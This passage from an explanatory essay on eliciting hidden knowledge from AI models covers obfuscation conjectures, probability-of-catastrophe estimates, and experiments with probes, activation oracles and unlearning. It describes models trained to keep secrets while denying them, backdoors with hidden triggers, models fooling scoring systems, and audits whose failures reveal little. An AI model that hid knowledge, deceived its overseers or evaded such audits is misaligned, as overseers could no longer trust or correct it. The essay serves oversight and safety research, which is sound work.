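With *n* = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, each with a 1 in 32 chance, so we expect about 32 hits. The chance of none is around one in 10¹⁴. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so it never produces a hit.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient program, the verifier, that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

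- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof, because the verifier may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. If the second condition required the verifier to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of this kind has a short proof. Allowing some exceptions makes the conjecture much weaker.

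An earlier version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits that always output 1. It turned out to be uninteresting, partly because a verifier could ignore the advice and try a few inputs. For the current version, Neyman reports some experiments with small reversible circuits, in which the reason for the property was obvious from the circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) considers randomly initialized neural networks instead of circuits, which brings the question closer to AI.

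Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists. For an obfuscated circuit, the explanation might be the original circuit and a record of how someone scrambled it, which would be short and easy to check but infeasible to recover afterwards. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the result about backdoors. If the explanation can't be found during training, the conjecture doesn't support the plan to follow training. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding explanations as the step where the plan is most likely to fail.

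Matolcsi's main objection is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words occur together in its training data, and researchers explaining the network have to accept this as a brute fact. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they explain nothing that matters for safety. He saw no clear way to decide which facts can be accepted without explanation.

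He also worries that a search for the best explanation could explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The search might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's deceptive plans. To prevent this, the search would have to be limited to what the model itself understands, which would require the definition of knowledge that the method was meant to avoid.

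In a 2026 reply, a researcher at the Center said that its plan had changed, and that it now aims to explain everything a network computes and to accept brute facts only about data from outside. One explanation, about as long as the list of the network's weights, should help answer most questions about the network, and unstructured details would need more computing time instead of more explanation. This removes the need to decide what the model understands, but it is more ambitious. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that its author's colleagues don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way, and says that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

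### Settling for a probability

If no method can cover every possible model, developers could try to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes one such plan. A second system estimates how likely each of the model's outputs is to be catastrophic, and developers train the model to lower the average estimate over the inputs it will receive.

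Testing the model on random inputs is a slow way to estimate that average. If one input in a million leads to a catastrophe, three million tests still have a 5% chance of missing every such input. A more capable model could also learn to fool the scoring system.

Researchers at the Center therefore want to estimate the average from the model's internal structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates the difference by estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. A structural estimate assumes that the unchecked scores balance out, so it divides the total of 60 by all 2³⁰ numbers, which gives about 0.00000006.

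Developers applying the same caution would not treat a thousand good answers as evidence about the next million. But the structural estimate is only as good as its starting assumption, and a network with a hidden trigger may violate whatever assumption developers make. The Center already has an algorithm that outperforms sampling on simple networks when results are averaged over random weights. But trained weights aren't random, and there is no reason to expect a hidden trigger in a network with random weights.

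An estimated probability also depends on the distribution of inputs, and choosing the wrong one can hide the problem. For Model D, a low estimate over ordinary traffic would be accurate but would give no protection against a user who has the key.

Averaging over models instead of inputs has a similar weakness. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show that a defender can get better guarantees if f comes from a fixed distribution rather than an attacker. But in their impossibility result, the attacker can choose f at random from a family of obfuscated circuits, and the defender still does no better than guessing. An average-case guarantee therefore helps only if training rarely produces models like these. And if a company trains one model and runs a million copies, a 1% chance that training went wrong means a 1% chance that every copy is unsafe.

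### Failure without any hard computation

These difficulties all come from facts that are hard to compute, but elicitation can fail even without such facts. Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside differences in computing power, so their theorem that training may produce an evaluation simulator even with flawless feedback doesn't depend on computational hardness.

In their framework, a training strategy consists of an objective, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm, and the objective can depend only on what the developers observe. More encouragingly, they also prove that in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so developers who reward correct answers also reward honesty. Problems begin when the agent meets situations that weren't in its training.

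Their example is an agent that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples without error, so an agent that reports whether the code works and an agent that reports what the engineer would think would both score perfectly. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first agent might know about the flaw from working out what the program does on one particular input, which may take almost no computation. If someone pointed out that input, the engineer could run the program and see it fail.

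Limiting the guarantee to facts that are easy to extract would therefore not make it attainable. If developers choose between agents only by their behaviour in training, they can't be certain of getting an honest one, however narrowly they define knowledge. The theorem is also no reason to include harder facts, since it would still apply if every relevant fact were easy to extract. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Real developers may face a further difficulty because this assumption might not hold, as it might not for the SmartVault's predictor and its owner.

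The most direct way around the theorem is to look inside the agents and prefer the one whose answers come from the same information as its actions. This seems possible for a model like Model B, because an overseer can find the stored factor and check whether the model's answers depend on it. In Model C, the overseer can't find the factor, and the result about backdoored circuits suggests they may not even be able to tell when the model is relying on something hidden. So a worst-case guarantee can't simply leave out facts that are hard to extract. It needs either some assurance that training won't produce models with facts hidden in this way, or a record of training that shows what those facts are.

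## What experiments on hidden knowledge in language models show

Experiments can partly answer whether ordinary training produces models like Model C. Researchers can't check every fact in a language model, but they can pick facts that the model doesn't state and measure how much work it takes to recover them.

### Answers a model recognizes but doesn't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the answers generated by three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with what a probe can find in the models' activations. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on obscure facts, such as who wrote a certain book or whom somebody married. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark which were right. If the model hadn't produced the correct answer, they added it from their dataset.

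They then gave every answer a score and paired each correct answer with each incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to give the answer, or how likely it is to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on other questions. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

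One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma's answers scored.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
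| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across all the questions, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge an answer always worked better than measuring how likely the model was to give it, so asking in a different way brings out some of what a model fails to say.

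For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. An overseer who only sampled answers would have concluded that the model didn't know the answers to these questions.

To extract such a fact, an overseer has to put the right answer on a list of candidates and score them all. This is easy when the question is which company made a bus, but laborious when it is whom someone married, since, as Gekhman and colleagues note, there are about 8.2 billion people to consider. A 300-digit *N* has far more possible factors than that. The experiments also tested only whether the probe scored the right answer above wrong answers that the model had sampled, so a longer list might include a wrong answer that scores higher.

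Recognizing an answer is also weaker evidence of knowledge than producing one. Model A would get a perfect K for its factor, because it can test each candidate by dividing *N* by it. A model can't calculate who made a bus, so if it ranks the manufacturers correctly, it must have stored something about them, unless the wording of the answers gives away the correct one.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) think such clues explain a good deal of probes' success. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they report that when models write free answers, ten visible features of the text can identify correct answers at least as well as a probe can. Gekhman and colleagues removed some of these clues by comparing answers to the same question, but their comparison of a probe with output probabilities doesn't rule out the others.

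Villuri and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only the answers YES and NO. They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered YES every time. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument it hadn't seen in training, gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time.

Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. Before answering, the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and the difference between them ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. The model always answered YES because the YES score was always higher. Suppose the YES score is usually higher by around 6 for valid conclusions and around 4 for invalid ones. The model will say YES to both, but an overseer who moves the cut-off from 0 to 5 can tell them apart. Moving the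 cut-off in the real model raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect.

In a harder task, the model had to work out where an ant would end up after a long series of moves. The probe scored 58% and the model's output scored 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Villuri and colleagues classify this as an absence of further knowledge, but only of the kind a linear probe could read.

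Other recent work also suggests that a model may have knowledge even when it gives a wrong answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that models encode whether a mathematical problem is solvable separately from whether they will say that it is. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed 230 facts through training and found that a model that had learned a fact for one task often couldn't use it for another. Elga and Rayo's access tables similarly describe people as having access to information for some tasks but not others.

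### Secrets that researchers planted

If a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, the fact may never have been there. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting the fact themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one:

- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
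- Another version gives advice suited to a user of one gender, and claims not to know the user's gender.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B obeys instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and won't reveal what they say.

The last one resembles Model C because it follows messages that a person can't read at a glance. But Base64 uses no key, so any computer can decode it.

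The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets, for instance by asking questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. The models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their instructions, so a failed audit couldn't mean that the secret was absent.

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. The best techniques didn't need access to the audited model's internals. Given the first few words of a confession, the model would often complete it, and it also revealed secrets when asked to write the user's side of the conversation. These techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the Base64 instructions. A guess at the gender would be right half the time, so that result is less impressive.

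Tools that read activations helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer a question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations. It is still stored in the weights, so an overseer who finds nothing in the activations during a refusal has learned very little about what the model knows.

When the auditor asked directly for the secret word, nearly every technique failed. The word was certainly there, so the techniques had missed it. But success rates rose notably when the researchers asked for it in another language, so these failures don't show that the word was hard to extract.

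Planted secrets can also be too easy to find. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the models with a secret word or gender on little besides that secret, which left traces throughout the models' activations. The tools became much less effective at finding the word after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They caution that a secret that emerges from longer and more complicated training may be more spread out, and therefore harder to find.

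### Asking one model about another's activations

Each probe answers only one question, so a new question requires training a new probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. These oracles are close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined for the SmartVault. They were trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a given point. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the equivalent of 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

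The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, which the oracles had never seen in training. They found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For the Base64 instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

Another test shows that such a miss is only weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The researchers taught several models six facts about each of 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time for the three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Yet the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. One possible explanation is that a name alone doesn't bring the favourite food into the activations,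 just as "dreamt" may not come to mind until someone asks the right question.

The oracles also raise false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues say that they often guess wrong and were not trained to express doubt. A later paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), points out that even correct answers can mislead. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then work out the answer itself by reading that text, as an overly powerful probe might.

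*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to avoid the need for an outside reader by training a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out. This persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but training it still requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### What a model can put into words

Research at Anthropic suggests that models can report only a small part of what they compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. At any moment only about 25 of these patterns are strongly active, and together they account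 for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

To test whether this small part controls what the model reports, the researchers told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped its choice for another in the activations just before it answered, either in the part that the lens can read or in the rest, which holds about 93% of the variation for a typical concept. The new choice became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed the readable part, but in only 5% when they changed the rest.

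The model can use information that isn't in the readable part. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts new lines in roughly the right places, so it must be keeping track of line length. The lens showed no numbers while the model was writing these lines. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered correctly, and numbers appeared in the lens. Nobody planted this count, but the model's behaviour shows that it was there, so the lens missed it. Asking was enough to reveal it, which is not true of Model C's factor.

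In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. The model said the passage was in French and named a French author, but it kept writing in Spanish. Its reports and its writing drew on different representations of the same fact. The two normally agree, but an overseer who relies on a model's reports can't assume that they come from the same information as its actions.

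The lens is still useful for finding concepts that don't appear in a model's output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But it can only find concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and many important ones don't, so an overseer who saw nothing worrying could still have missed something.

### Facts that training was supposed to remove

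Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous information, which is called unlearning. If the model then fails to answer questions about that information, the facts may be gone or just hard to extract. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a way to tell which is the case.

Their standard for removal is mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

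I(U(θ); Y) = 0

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation. This is the broadest definition we have considered, and it makes sense here because developers want to be sure that nobody can ever recover the fact.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and then asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, so if the model could now answer, the information must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

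They measured the recovery rate, the accuracy of the unlearned model after this retraining divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70%, for instance, the rate would be about 88%. For facts that the model had learned in its main training, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method they tried, so the methods had hidden most of these facts without removing them.

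The result was different for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model in a separate step. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which may be little better than guessing, since a guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Deeb and Roger don't conclude that these birthdays were gone. Retraining works by undoing whatever hides the facts in general, so it might fail if each fact were hidden in its own way. Similarly, if a version of Model D stored many encrypted facts, unlocking a few would unlock the rest only if the same key opened them all.

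To check their test, they also built a model that they knew still stored the birthdays. Its accuracy on them had fallen to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test can find facts hidden in that particular way.

Later studies found that it often takes much less to recover forgotten knowledge. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model can recover forgotten answers after training on sentences of the same form about different people or things, while sentences about the same people in a different form didn't have this effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation from experiments on simpler networks, where training on unrelated material mostly moved the weights back toward their values before unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that facts could be recovered even without retraining,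 often more easily with questions requiring several steps of reasoning than with direct ones.

Some models need more retraining than others to recover forgotten facts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measurement, taken before any retraining, that predicts how quickly a model will recover them. Models with higher measurements needed fewer training steps (a correlation of −0.70), but the measurement couldn't predict which facts a model would recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that slows recovery more than older methods do, though not as much as training a new model without the facts does.

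The best available control may be to compare a model that seems to have forgotten a fact with one that never learned it. Almost any model can learn a fact again with enough training, so quick recovery is weak evidence that the model kept the fact unless we know how long the other model would take. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives both models the same retraining and counts only the difference between them, although its experiments use databases of linked facts, not language models. Conditional probing similarly subtracts what a probe could get from the input alone.

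### What a failed search shows

When one of these methods recovers a fact, and the researchers have ruled out lucky guesses and work done by the method itself, the result shows that the fact was in the model and that anyone could extract it with about the same effort. That effort was often small. Recovering the secrets about gender took a single completed sentence, and recovering the forgotten facts took a short round of training on 628 questions.

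A failure tells us much less. Suppose overseers think that a model is equally likely to have a certain kind of secret or not. They search with a method that finds such secrets with probability s and never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the secret is

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

| How often the method finds a secret that is there | Chance of a secret after a failed search |
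|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 21% | 44% |
| 0% | 50% |

The second row uses the activation oracle's success rate for secret words. After the oracle fails, the overseers should be almost as worried as they were before. The last row applies to any feasible search for Model C's factor, and they would learn nothing from such a search. Repeating the search helps only if the new attempt could succeed where the last one failed.

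Overseers also need an estimate of s, which researchers can measure only on facts they know are present, either because they planted them or because the model's behaviour reveals them. Planted facts may be easier to find than facts a model learned in ordinary training, as the secrets in the early secret-keeping models were. A method that finds 90% of planted secrets could therefore find a much smaller share in practice, and a failed search would then be less reassuring than the first row suggests.

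None of these experiments tests whether ordinary training produces facts that are computationally hard to extract. Most of the studies used models of only one or two sizes, so they can't show how the computation needed for extraction grows with model size. Villuri and colleagues did compare sizes and found that the probe's advantage over the model's own output scores shrank from about 8 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters to about 1 at 8 billion. This result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from short logic problems whose answers were easy to extract from every model.

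To test whether obfuscated facts arise in models when nobody intends them, researchers would need a fact that a model demonstrably uses and that nobody planted, such as the length of a line of text. They would then have to measure how much computation it takes to extract that fact from larger and larger models. Planting an obfuscated fact wouldn't answer the question, because the obfuscation would be intentional.
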